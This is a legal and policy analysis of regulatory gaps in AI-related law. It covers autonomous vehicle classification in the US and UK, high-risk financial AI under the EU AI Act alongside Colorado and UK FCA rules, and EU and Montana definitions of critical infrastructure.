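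Regulators sort driving software on a scale from 0 to 5 developed by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At Level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and needs nobody on board to help.

Most Level 4 taxis comply with the federal standards by keeping their steering wheels and pedals. A taxi's brakes have to meet a federal standard, but no federal standard tests whether the taxi can give way at a junction or find its way around roadworks. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which originally gave most carmakers until 2029 to comply. It tests a backup system in a few set situations, including some with a pedestrian dummy.

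NHTSA acknowledged the gap when it exempted the robotaxi firm Zoox from some equipment standards. The Axios article *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes the ruling, in which the agency says there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver. The agency added that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

The changes proposed to the standards so far only remove obstacles for manufacturers that want to leave out the steering wheel, and none would test the software that replaces the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to free vehicles without manual controls from the rules on wipers and defrosters, and in June it proposed to adapt the brake rules, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific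 Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that a further proposal in October would set equipment rules, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only software can drive.

### California's definition of an autonomous vehicle

No federal standard covers driving, so states have made their own rules and have to define which vehicles those rules cover. California's Vehicle Code excludes systems that assist a driver but can't drive the vehicle without a person's active control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has taken the same approach in its regulations. The DMV's draft *Autonomous Vehicles Modified Regulatory Text* (2020) excluded vehicles that can't keep driving "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person", which describes Level 2.

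Makers of vehicles inside the definition face heavy duties. The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones. Before offering a commercial service, a maker of cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, the figure is 500,000 miles at each stage. The maker must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. When a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, police can send the company a notice, since there is no driver to ticket.

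The California DMV can also restrict where, when and how fast a fleet drives. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after some of them drove into a construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford's *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (2026).

Of all these duties, the safety case comes closest to checking the driving itself, but it is not a test. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV recognises that no single safety standard for automated driving exists, so it asks makers to describe the methods they chose and how their evidence supports the case. It does not require them to hand over all of that evidence.

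These duties do not apply to a Level 2 car, even if its software steers, brakes and changes lanes across a whole city. The exclusion is deliberate, and it is reasonable as long as a licensed driver watches the road and answers for what the car does. That justification weakens as the software improves, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. A maker can also keep a car at Level 2 by telling customers to supervise it, much as a chatbot maker can disclaim a medical purpose.

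The 2026 rules make it harder for a company to avoid regulation by calling its system "driver assistance." The definition now gives examples of evidence the DMV may use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including the maker's own demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media coverage. If a company sells "driver assistance" but films its cars driving unsupervised, the DMV could use those videos as evidence. But the change only affects how the DMV can prove that a vehicle is autonomous. Supervised systems are still excluded by the statute, which the DMV can't amend.

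### Federal crash reports cover Level 2

Federal crash reporting covers more vehicles than California's permits do. A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. From June 2025, when a narrower version took effect, through the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 787 alleged crashes involving Level 2 systems and 517 involving automated driving. We can't tell from these counts which kind is safer, because far more Level 2 cars are on the road.

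NHTSA's crash-reporting order gives the agency information but doesn't set a standard that cars must meet. It rests on a discretionary enforcement power, and the agency is drafting a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. A sidewalk robot that knocks someone over probably doesn't have to be reported, because the agency's powers cover only motor vehicles.

### The UK's self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of a scale of automation levels. A vehicle passes if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The transport secretary can then authorise the vehicle for particular places and circumstances. British law therefore has a general test of how well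 a vehicle drives, which US federal standards lack.

Much of the Act still relies on older road traffic law. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This wording is close to that of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines dangerous driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver. The test of legality also draws on older law. A self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if a person in control would have committed an offence, or incurred a penalty charge, by driving the same way. Here the comparison with a human driver is useful because it applies a large body of existing rules to software without rewriting them.

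The Act creates new definitions of who is responsible. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in a position to take control while the car drives itself. That person is immune from prosecution for the driving but keeps other duties, such as insurance. If a vehicle can travel with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The Act avoids the gap that the missing lift attendant left because it names who takes over the driver's duties.

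The government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, although passenger permits under the 2024 Act allow pilot services earlier. A Level 2 car doesn't meet the self-driving test because its driver must be ready to intervene at once, and the driver stays responsible under the 1988 Act. Under the 2024 Act, however, ministers can reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and a firm commits an offence if its marketing is likely to mislead people into thinking that an ordinary car can drive itself.

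A pavement robot may be a motor vehicle under British law. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines a motor vehicle as a mechanically propelled one "intended or adapted for use on roads", and a road includes any highway, normally with the pavement beside it. Similar wording in the United States usually excludes these robots. The Highway Act 1835 forbids driving carriages on footways in England and Wales. A robot fails the self-driving test if remote staff watch it, ready to step in. Without that monitoring, its maker still has to explain how it can legally travel on a pavement.

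### Three machines

| Machine | US federal law | US state law | UK Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Motor vehicle. Equipment standards, recalls and crash reporting apply | In California, not an autonomous vehicle. No permit or safety case | Fails the self-driving test. The driver is responsible |
| Level 4 taxi with a steering wheel | Motor vehicle. Equipment standards, recalls and crash reporting apply | In California, needs permits, test miles and a safety case | Can pass. Needs authorisation and a licensed operator |
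| Pavement robot with remote staff watching | Usually not a motor vehicle, so none of these apply | In many states, limits on speed and weight, and compulsory insurance | Fails the self-driving test. Its status under older law is unclear |

A Level 2 car and a Level 4 taxi have nearly the same federal duties, although only the Level 2 car has a licensed driver. If both drive into the same roadworks in California, the DMV can take the taxi off the freeway within days. It can't use its autonomous vehicle powers against the Level 2 car, so any action against the software would have to come from NHTSA or a lawsuit.

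### Whether recalls, state law and liability fill the gap

NHTSA doesn't need a driving standard to act against bad driving software. The federal definition of a defect includes any defect in a vehicle's performance, and the agency can require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. It has done so over software errors and systems that people could use outside their limits. Companies also recall vehicles without an order. Waymo recalled about 3,500 after one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

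Under Title 49, a company that complies with every federal standard can still be liable at common law, so a taxi firm can't defeat a claim just by showing that its mirrors are certified. Because there is no federal driving standard, states are free to write their own.

Some people consider a record on real roads better evidence than any track test. Waymo reported in 2023 that its cars clearly outperformed comparable human drivers over more than seven million miles. The Congressional Research Service cautions that comparisons are difficult because such cars drive only in limited areas, that software changes can make old results a poor guide, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to assess safety. Cathy Chase, who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios there was "no evidence yet that they're safe".

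For the Level 4 taxi in California, existing law fills much of the gap. The state receives a safety case before the service starts and can restrict the fleet afterwards. Elsewhere, protection depends on the state, and the federal equivalent of the safety case is a voluntary self-assessment, which 33 companies have filed since 2017. Recalls, like lawsuits, mostly come after something has gone wrong, and a federal investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months.

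The argument is weaker for the Level 2 car, which is subject to recalls and liability but not to any advance check of its software. It is weakest for the pavement robot, which usually isn't subject to vehicle recalls or to a permit that depends on its software. But a 100-pound robot moving at walking pace can't do the damage a car can, so most states have some reason to require only insurance and a speed limit.

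### Planned competency standards

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. It plans to identify the driving behaviours, or competencies, that a system must master and to test each one. Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* links the effort to robotaxi incidents in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews. The agency scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. Binding tests are therefore unlikely before the end of the decade.

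Progress is slow partly because a federal standard must be objective, so that any laboratory running the test gets the same result. This is easy for stopping distance but harder for driving, which is mostly judgement in unstaged situations, and a company can tune its software to pass a known set of manoeuvres. The United Nations vehicle rules adopted in June 2026, with American and British support, cover the driving system's general performance but rely heavily on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale. NHTSA describes its own project as the first that can meet the objectivity requirement, which suggests that it doesn't expect to copy the UN rules as they stand.

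To close the gap, a federal standard would have to test how the software drives and apply to every vehicle that software drives, including those with steering wheels. NHTSA's plan seems to meet both conditions for Levels 3 to 5, but it doesn't cover Level 2. A test at the time of manufacture also wouldn't cover software that the company replaces later, unless the standard or the recall power dealt with updates.

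A weak federal standard could also reduce protection. Under Title 49, once a federal standard is in force, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. NHTSA wants a single national standard to end what it calls a "patchwork" of state rules, and a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would also have the federal government set safety standards for automated driving, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. If NHTSA adopted a test of twenty manoeuvres on a track, a robotaxi firm could argue that California's safety case is a different standard for the same aspect of performance and must be dropped. California would answer that a permit to operate on its roads is not a standard for building cars. If the firm won, its taxis would face less scrutiny in California than they do today.

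## Financial products, licensed firms and general-purpose assistants

Unlike device and vehicle laws, which describe machines, financial law describes contracts and the firms that may sell them. AI laws have borrowed both kinds of category. The EU AI Act names financial products, such as life insurance, while some American laws exempt banks or insurers because another regulator already supervises them. A chatbot that tells a user what to do with a pension sells no financial product and holds no financial licence, so both methods can miss it.

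### Credit and insurance in the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Two of them are financial:

- Point 5(b) covers AI intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except AI that detects financial fraud.
- Point 5(c) covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons", but only in life and health insurance.

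A natural person is a human being, so neither point covers a system that scores companies.

The Act defines none of these financial terms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), part of the May draft, supplies meanings for them, partly from older law. For insurance, it uses Solvency II, the 2009 directive on insurers' capital. Life insurance can be understood as the classes in that directive's Annex II, and health insurance covers two classes from its non-life list, accident and sickness. The Commission adds private long-term care insurance and personal pensions because of their importance to people's livelihoods. It excludes insurance-based investment products, a category from a 2014 regulation. Some life policies linked to investment funds therefore seem to meet the definition taken from Solvency II but also fall under the exclusion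 taken from the 2014 regulation.

For credit, the Commission relies on the heading above point 5, which speaks of essential services. A score counts if it helps decide whether someone gets a loan, a mortgage, a home, electricity or a phone contract, so a phone company's scoring system can be high-risk as well as a bank's. On the Commission's reading, all of these fall outside the two points:

- car and home insurance
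- the handling of claims, even under a health policy
- share purchases, complex financial instruments and margin trading (borrowing against securities the client already owns)
- premium credit cards, and loans for travel or leisure
- the setting of interest rates, if a separate system did the scoring
- the valuing of collateral, and the monitoring of loans after the lender has granted them

Annex III doesn't mention investment advice either. According to the draft, software that sorts customers to check whether a product suits them is outside point 5(b), as long as the result isn't used in a credit assessment.

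The legislature named only life and health insurance, so it left out car insurance deliberately. Its reason, given in recital 58, is that life and health cover can affect a person's livelihood and that bad systems can exclude people. That reason also applies to car insurance to some extent, because EU law requires drivers to insure their vehicles, and someone whom a pricing model shuts out can't lawfully drive to work. Equality law forbids EU insurers to charge men and women different premiums, and data protection law also applies, but neither requires insurers to test their models before using them.

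The exclusion of claims is harder to defend on policy grounds. A system that decides whether the insurer pays a hospital bill affects the policyholder at least as much as one that sets the premium, and the Commission accepts that the outcome may affect how people benefit from their insurance. But the clause covers only "risk assessment and pricing", so the Commission had little room to include claims decisions.

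Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how a firm divides up its software. If one integrated system scores borrowers and sets their interest rates, all of it is high-risk, but if the lender uses two systems, only the scoring system is. A lender that wants to keep its travel-loan scoring out of the Act must show the authorities that it intends the system solely for non-essential loans. The exception in point 5(b) applies only if a system's main purpose is to detect fraud, although its output may then feed into the credit decision. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, but a fraud tool that counts as a separate system is still outside it.

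Banks' capital models raise the same question. The "use test" in EU banking law requires a bank that calculates its capital requirements with its own ratings of borrowers to use those ratings in running its business too. The Commission says the use test doesn't by itself make a capital model high-risk. A capital model that also scores loan applicants is high-risk, but if a separate scoring system takes the model's rating as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. An unfair pattern in the rating could then affect applicants even though the AI Act doesn't regulate the capital model. The scoring system's maker still has to examine its own data, which should catch some of this.

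Under the transitional rule, a scoring system already in use loses its exemption once it has changed enough. The Commission says banking law will be relevant in deciding this too, specifically the capital rules' definition of a material change.

### Excusing firms that another regulator supervises

Colorado's 2024 AI act took the other approach. It would have required developers of high-risk AI, and the firms using it, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, including decisions on lending and insurance. It then excused many of the firms that lend and insure:

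- A bank or credit union, with its affiliates and subsidiaries, counted as "in full compliance" if a banking regulator examined it under rules on high-risk AI. Those rules had to be at least substantially equivalent to the act and had to require regular audits for discrimination.
- An insurer counted as compliant if it was subject to an earlier Colorado statute on insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms. The same went for the developer of an AI system that an insurer used, if that statute applied to the developer.

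The condition for banks required the other rules to be equivalent, while insurers needed only to be subject to another statute and its rules. Colorado's insurance commissioner started with life insurance when writing rules under that statute, so a home insurer could arguably have counted as compliant before its line of business had any detailed rules. That would have been a timing gap, like the one for drones.

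These clauses were never tested. The act's start date moved from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed that replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

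Colorado's new law covers automated technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about consumers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists financial and lending services and insurance among the areas covered. The law focuses on disclosure, documentation and consumers' rights, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to carry out impact assessments. A law that names lending as an activity covers banks as well as online lenders unless another clause exempts banks. The new law replaces the 2024 act, so a bank or insurer can no longer rely on the old act's exemptions and needs an equivalent in the new text.

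### Exempting a firm or exempting its data

Many state privacy laws base exemptions on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the federal law on how financial institutions handle customers' information, but the exemptions differ in scope. Virginia's law exempts both the financial institutions subject to the act and the data subject to it, while California's exempts only the data.

Suppose a bank owns a budgeting app through a subsidiary and buys a credit-scoring model from a software supplier.

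| | Exemption for the firm | Exemption for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Exempt in everything it does, including how it handles job applicants' data | Exempt only for customers' financial information |
| Subsidiary with the app | Exempt if the clause names affiliates, or if the subsidiary is itself a financial institution | Exempt only for information the federal act governs |
| Supplier of the model | Usually gains nothing | Exempt for the bank's customer data that it handles |

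Exempting the firm is simple to apply and spares it a second regulator. But the usual justification, that bank examiners already look at lending, hardly applies to the software a bank uses to hire staff. The exemption also leaves the supplier with duties while its customer has none. That matters in laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which divided duties between the developer, who knows how a system was built, and the user, who sees how it affects people.

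The exemption can also cover more firms than its name suggests. The 1999 act defines a financial institution using a list of "financial" activities in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, so federal rules count some car dealers that lease vehicles as financial institutions. A state privacy law that exempts financial institutions may therefore exempt those dealers.

A legislature can also exempt an activity, as the EU did with fraud detection. That exemption covers the bank, the subsidiary and the supplier, but only for the fraud tool.

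### Ireland and the missing definition of a financial institution

The AI Act doesn't exempt banks or insurers, but the 2024 text makes some duties easier for them. A financial institution that complies with EU financial law on internal governance is treated as meeting most of the duty to run a quality management system. Its usual financial supervisor also normally enforces the Act against it. The Act never defines "financial institution", and older EU laws define it differently. The bank capital regulation uses the term for certain firms other than banks. The 2015 anti-money-laundering directive also excludes banks from the term but includes life insurers.

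During the Omnibus negotiations, Ireland asked for a separate definition and suggested a list of regulations "similar to Annex I for products". It also wanted consultation if the banking sector could not meet the deadline then planned for August 2027. Its comment appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a March working paper that collects the views of 21 governments.

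A list would let a firm look up its status, but it would be closed, as Annex I is, so a lender that holds only a national licence might be left off. That lender would then carry more duties than its competitors, the reverse of a coverage gap. The argument against a list is that the Act already limits the relief to institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial law, which arguably settles most cases. The preamble also mentions banks, insurers and insurance intermediaries, though it isn't binding. With or without a list, a software company that sells a scoring model to banks must build the full quality system, while a bank that develops the same model itself gets the relief.

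### Money advice from a general-purpose assistant

Neither a list of products nor a list of firms was designed to deal with general-purpose assistants. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, commissioned a review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice.

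A business needs FCA authorisation if it carries on an activity specified in law, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business". The Treasury decides what is specified, and the FCA can recommend changes. Advising on investments is a specified activity. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. "Targeted support" falls between the two and allows authorised firms to recommend a course of action to a group of customers with similar characteristics.

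An assistant that tells a user to check whether their employer matches their contributions is giving guidance, but one that reads the user's statements and then tells them to move their pension into a particular fund seems to be making a personal recommendation. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice on investments only when they make a personal recommendation. The test is stricter for anyone else, including a business without authorisation, because advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can be enough.

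The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, according to Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes this but acknowledges legal complications. One of them is probably the business test. An AI company may say that it sells a general tool and isn't in the business of advising anyone, but it charges for subscriptions, and the tool's answers can be as specific as an adviser's letter. The dispute matters because carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence.

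Mills says the rules come under strain when AI moves from informing people to making recommendations, even if the user still makes the decision. Regulated firms told the review that they can't offer the personalised help that unregulated assistants give. Leaving those assistants unregulated would become more awkward if AI companies took referral fees or payment for ranking products, since that begins to resemble arranging or promoting them.

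In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, so even personal advice on a mortgage, a debt or a car insurance policy is outside the definition. The act excludes banks, but not their separate advisory subsidiaries. It also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. The exclusion is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer to one user about her own portfolio, but the company could still argue that it is in the business of selling a general tool rather than advice.

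### One household, four systems

A couple apply for a mortgage, and the lender's AI scores them. Another system, which checks for forged documents, wrongly flags a payslip and blocks the application. Their car insurer uses AI to set their premium. One of them asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to move an old pension. The table compares their legal position in the EU, once the high-risk duties apply, with their position in the UK.

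| System | EU AI Act | UK financial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage score | High-risk | Apply to the lender |
| Fraud block | Not high-risk | Apply to the lender |
| Car insurance price | Not high-risk | Apply to the insurer |
| Chatbot's pension advice | Not in Annex III, but the chatbot must make clear that it is a machine | Don't apply, on the FCA's position |

In the EU, the couple's protection depends on which system turned them down. If it was the credit-scoring system, its maker had to check the training data and provide for human oversight. If it was the fraud tool, those duties don't apply, even though the couple lose the house either way. The exception is defensible because lenders have to act quickly on fraud and detailed documentation could help forgers. The couple can still use data protection law to contest a decision that a machine made alone.

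In the UK, the FCA regulates the lender and the insurer whichever software they use, and the couple can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The couple has neither protection when they ask the chatbot instead.

### Whether the existing conduct rules are enough

Mills concludes that the UK framework "remains fit for purpose", mainly on the basis of two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for what their firm does. Both apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a bank that replaces a loan officer with a model keeps the same obligations. Firms that responded to the review wanted clearer guidance on applying these rules to AI, and none asked for a different system of accountability. The FCA can provide that guidance without new legislation, and it published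 examples of good and poor practice in October 2026.

The case is strong for banks and insurers. This approach also has an advantage over Annex III, because a regulator that supervises the firm doesn't have to decide whether a fraud tool and a scoring tool are one system or two. But it still depends on supervision. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in October that some firms were building tools that exclude vulnerable customers or were overstating what their tools can do. Mills also expects the rules to come under strain as AI acts with less human involvement, for example when a firm has to show that a customer understood thousands of small decisions made on her behalf.

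The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime don't cover the chatbot, because they bind only firms that the FCA regulates. General consumer law may offer some redress, but its effectiveness can depend on the context, according to a finding Mills cites from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Grice reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots.

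Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". These could correct the mistaken belief, but they wouldn't give anyone access to the ombudsman. They might also help a provider argue that it never meant to give advice, much as a "not medical advice" disclaimer helps the maker of a health app.

Mills recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose assistants within three to six months, so by January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it where it is. As a middle course, the Treasury can use the Designated Activities Regime to bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring the provider to become a fully authorised firm. Members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether ChatGPT should come within its remit (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating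 ChatGPT*). By 10 September the regulator was considering such a review (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*).

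## Critical infrastructure lists and the sectors they leave out

Mistakes by AI that helps run a water network can affect everyone on the network, even though the AI doesn't decide anyone's loan or pension. Point 2 of Annex III of the EU AI Act therefore classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component for running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from a 2022 directive that covers eleven sectors, but point 2 covers only some of them.

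### The directive behind the definition

*Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) requires many operators of essential services to prepare for disruptions such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. It defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". Essential services are those crucial for society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists these services by sector, from electricity generation to wholesale food distribution, and member states can add others.

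The directive has a separate term, "critical entity", for an operator that a member state has officially identified as critical. The operator must provide an essential service, have its critical infrastructure in that state, and be important enough that an incident would cause significant disruption. The state judges the disruption by factors such as how many people use the service, the operator's market share and whether users have alternatives.

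The AI Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and that definition doesn't mention designation. In its draft guidelines, however, the European Commission reads the reference as covering AI only if a designated operator uses it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system would fall outside point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, if an undesignated operator used it.

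This reading is easier to apply, because a waterworks can tell whether the state has designated it but might struggle to judge whether its service is "crucial". The legal argument for it is weaker, because the Commission adds a condition that the borrowed definition lacks and so lets each state's choices determine the scope of an EU law. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission holds that classification under Article 6(2) has a uniform effect in every member state, but under its reading of point 2, a pump controller could be high-risk in one country and not in another.

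States had to designate their critical operators by 17 July 2026. *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (Teige, 2026) reports, from a minister's reply to parliament, that Denmark was still doing so almost four months later. The AI Act's duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, so Denmark still has time. But a state that designates operators late, or designates few of them, also reduces the AI Act's reach on its territory.

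### Eleven sectors compared

| Sector in the directive | Covered by point 2 of Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity, gas, and district heating and cooling are in. Oil and hydrogen are out, and so are the nuclear parts of power plants |
| Transport | Road traffic is in. Air, rail, shipping and public transport are out |
| Banking | Out |
| Financial market infrastructure | Out |
| Health | Out |
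| Drinking water | In |
| Waste water | In, on the Commission's reading |
| Digital infrastructure | In |
| Public administration | Out |
| Space | Out |
| Food | Out |

The AI Act's list omits six of the directive's sectors entirely. The Commission's 2021 draft already named road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, more than a year before the EU adopted the directive. The legislature later added digital infrastructure and defined it by reference to that sector in the directive, so it knew about the other sectors and left them out deliberately. Recital 55 gives a reason only for including the listed areas, which is that failures there could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

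Waste water is the hardest sector to classify. The directive lists it separately from drinking water, and in ordinary language a sewage plant doesn't supply water. The Commission nevertheless counts the collection, treatment and disposal of waste water as part of "supply of water". Its only sewage example is a system that predicts overflows affecting drinking water, which would arguably fit even a narrow reading. If the Court of Justice read "supply of water" literally, AI that runs an ordinary sewage plant would not be covered.

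The reasoning in Recital 55 fits hospitals well, since a failure there could kill patients within minutes. Some hospital AI is high-risk for other reasons, such as emergency triage systems and medical software that needs third-party assessment. Neither category covers software that controls a hospital's oxygen supply, ventilation or power, unless that software is part of a product that Annex I covers.

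Leaving out banking matters less. The Commission does not count systems that only prevent non-physical harm as "safety components", so a payment system's AI would not qualify even if point 2 included banks. Credit scoring is high-risk under a separate point. The data centres that banks rely on belong to digital infrastructure, and a fire-alarm controller in one would be high-risk if the state had designated the centre's operator.

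An AI system that controls pasteurisation at a large dairy could make thousands of people ill. Food safety law already covers the dairy and its milk, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on training data or human oversight. Adding food to point 2 would also bring in the directive's limits. The directive covers only food businesses that are large-scale industrial producers or processors, or that work in logistics and wholesale distribution, so it would leave out a small cheesemaker.

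Most harm from a space failure is indirect, for example when ships lose their navigation signal. A few systems, such as software that steers satellites away from collisions, protect property directly. Even if the legislature added space to point 2, the definition would exclude infrastructure that the EU owns or runs as part of its space programme, because the directive excludes it.

A limit of this kind already affects nuclear power. The EU directive's preamble excludes the "specifically nuclear elements" of electricity generation, which other treaties and laws cover. The Commission concludes that point 2 doesn't cover AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although it could cover AI in a plant's electrical components. South Korea's AI Basic Act names nuclear facilities. Nuclear operators need licences and face close inspection, so the EU exclusion leaves less of a gap than the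 one for hospitals.

When one EU act refers to another, the reference includes later amendments. The Commission must report by June 2029 on whether the directive's list of sectors needs changing. If the EU added a sector, the AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure would expand, but this would help little because the areas named in point 2 would stay the same.

### Safety without cybersecurity

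The Commission applies the safety-component condition more narrowly to infrastructure than to products. A product's AI component can qualify because its failure would endanger people, but for infrastructure the Commission looks mainly at whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances because it finds no direct link to potential harm, even though it accepts that wrong forecasts can affect grid stability and lead to supply malfunctions.

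Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Cameras that guard the perimeter of an electricity site count, but robots that patrol a heating plant don't, because they can only detect problems. A sensor that recognises heavy objects on a weak bridge counts, even though the bridge operates without it. The Commission compares the sensor to an emergency button. Predictive maintenance for roads doesn't count, partly because the road system "can function without it".

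Recital 55 also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Suppose a waterworks uses one AI system to set the chlorine dose, with a safety function that stops the pumps if the dose becomes dangerous, and another to watch the control network for intruders. Only the dosing system can be high-risk, even though a fault in the other could also poison customers by letting an attacker get in unnoticed and change the dose.

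The exclusion is deliberate. The EU already has a cybersecurity directive, adopted on the same day as the 2022 directive, that requires operators to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The AI Act's duties would also slow the makers of security tools, who have to change their products as attackers change their methods. But the cybersecurity directive mainly binds the waterworks, and the maker of the detection software still doesn't have the AI Act's duties to test the software's accuracy and document its training data.

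The word "solely" limits the exclusion, so software that detects an intruder and also closes a valve probably falls within point 2, because it has a direct safety function. The Commission complicates this by excluding components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. An intruder is a third party, yet the perimeter cameras still fall within point 2.

### The American definition and Montana's law

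The usual American definition of critical infrastructure, which Congress enacted in 2001 and codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), doesn't mention sectors. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the United States that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. A 2013 presidential directive named 16 sectors under this definition, and a 2024 memorandum kept them:

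- chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, commercial facilities
- communications, information technology, energy, nuclear facilities, dams
- water and wastewater, food and agriculture, health care, emergency services
- financial services, transport, government facilities

The federal sectors cover sewage plants, hospitals, banks and food, but space has no sector of its own. But the definition of critical infrastructure sets a high threshold for any single facility. Losing one town's sewage plant would hardly debilitate the United States, so a lawyer could argue that a duty attached to the federal definition doesn't apply to that plant. Congress wrote the definition for national planning, which doesn't require deciding the status of each building.

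Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the first state laws to tie a duty about AI to critical infrastructure, though its main purpose is to restrain government. If a state or local restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes infringes fundamental rights, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) requires the restriction to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act also requires a risk management policy if a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a "critical infrastructure facility".

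The Act borrows its definition of a facility from a state law on trespass. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) begins with the federal definition, copied almost word for word, but the Act uses the next definition, which lists 22 kinds of site. These include power stations, refineries, water treatment plants, sewage plants, dams, mines, prisons and steel mills with electric arc furnaces. The list reflects concern about people breaking into industrial sites, and it doesn't include hospitals, banks or food factories.

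The Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) amended this list in the same session, adding broadband and wired communications and removing a condition that most sites had to have a fence or warning signs. The condition made sense for trespass, since fences and signs tell people to keep out, but it would have made an AI duty depend on whether a site had them. The amendment apparently became law shortly before the AI Act, so even a static reference would probably adopt the new list.

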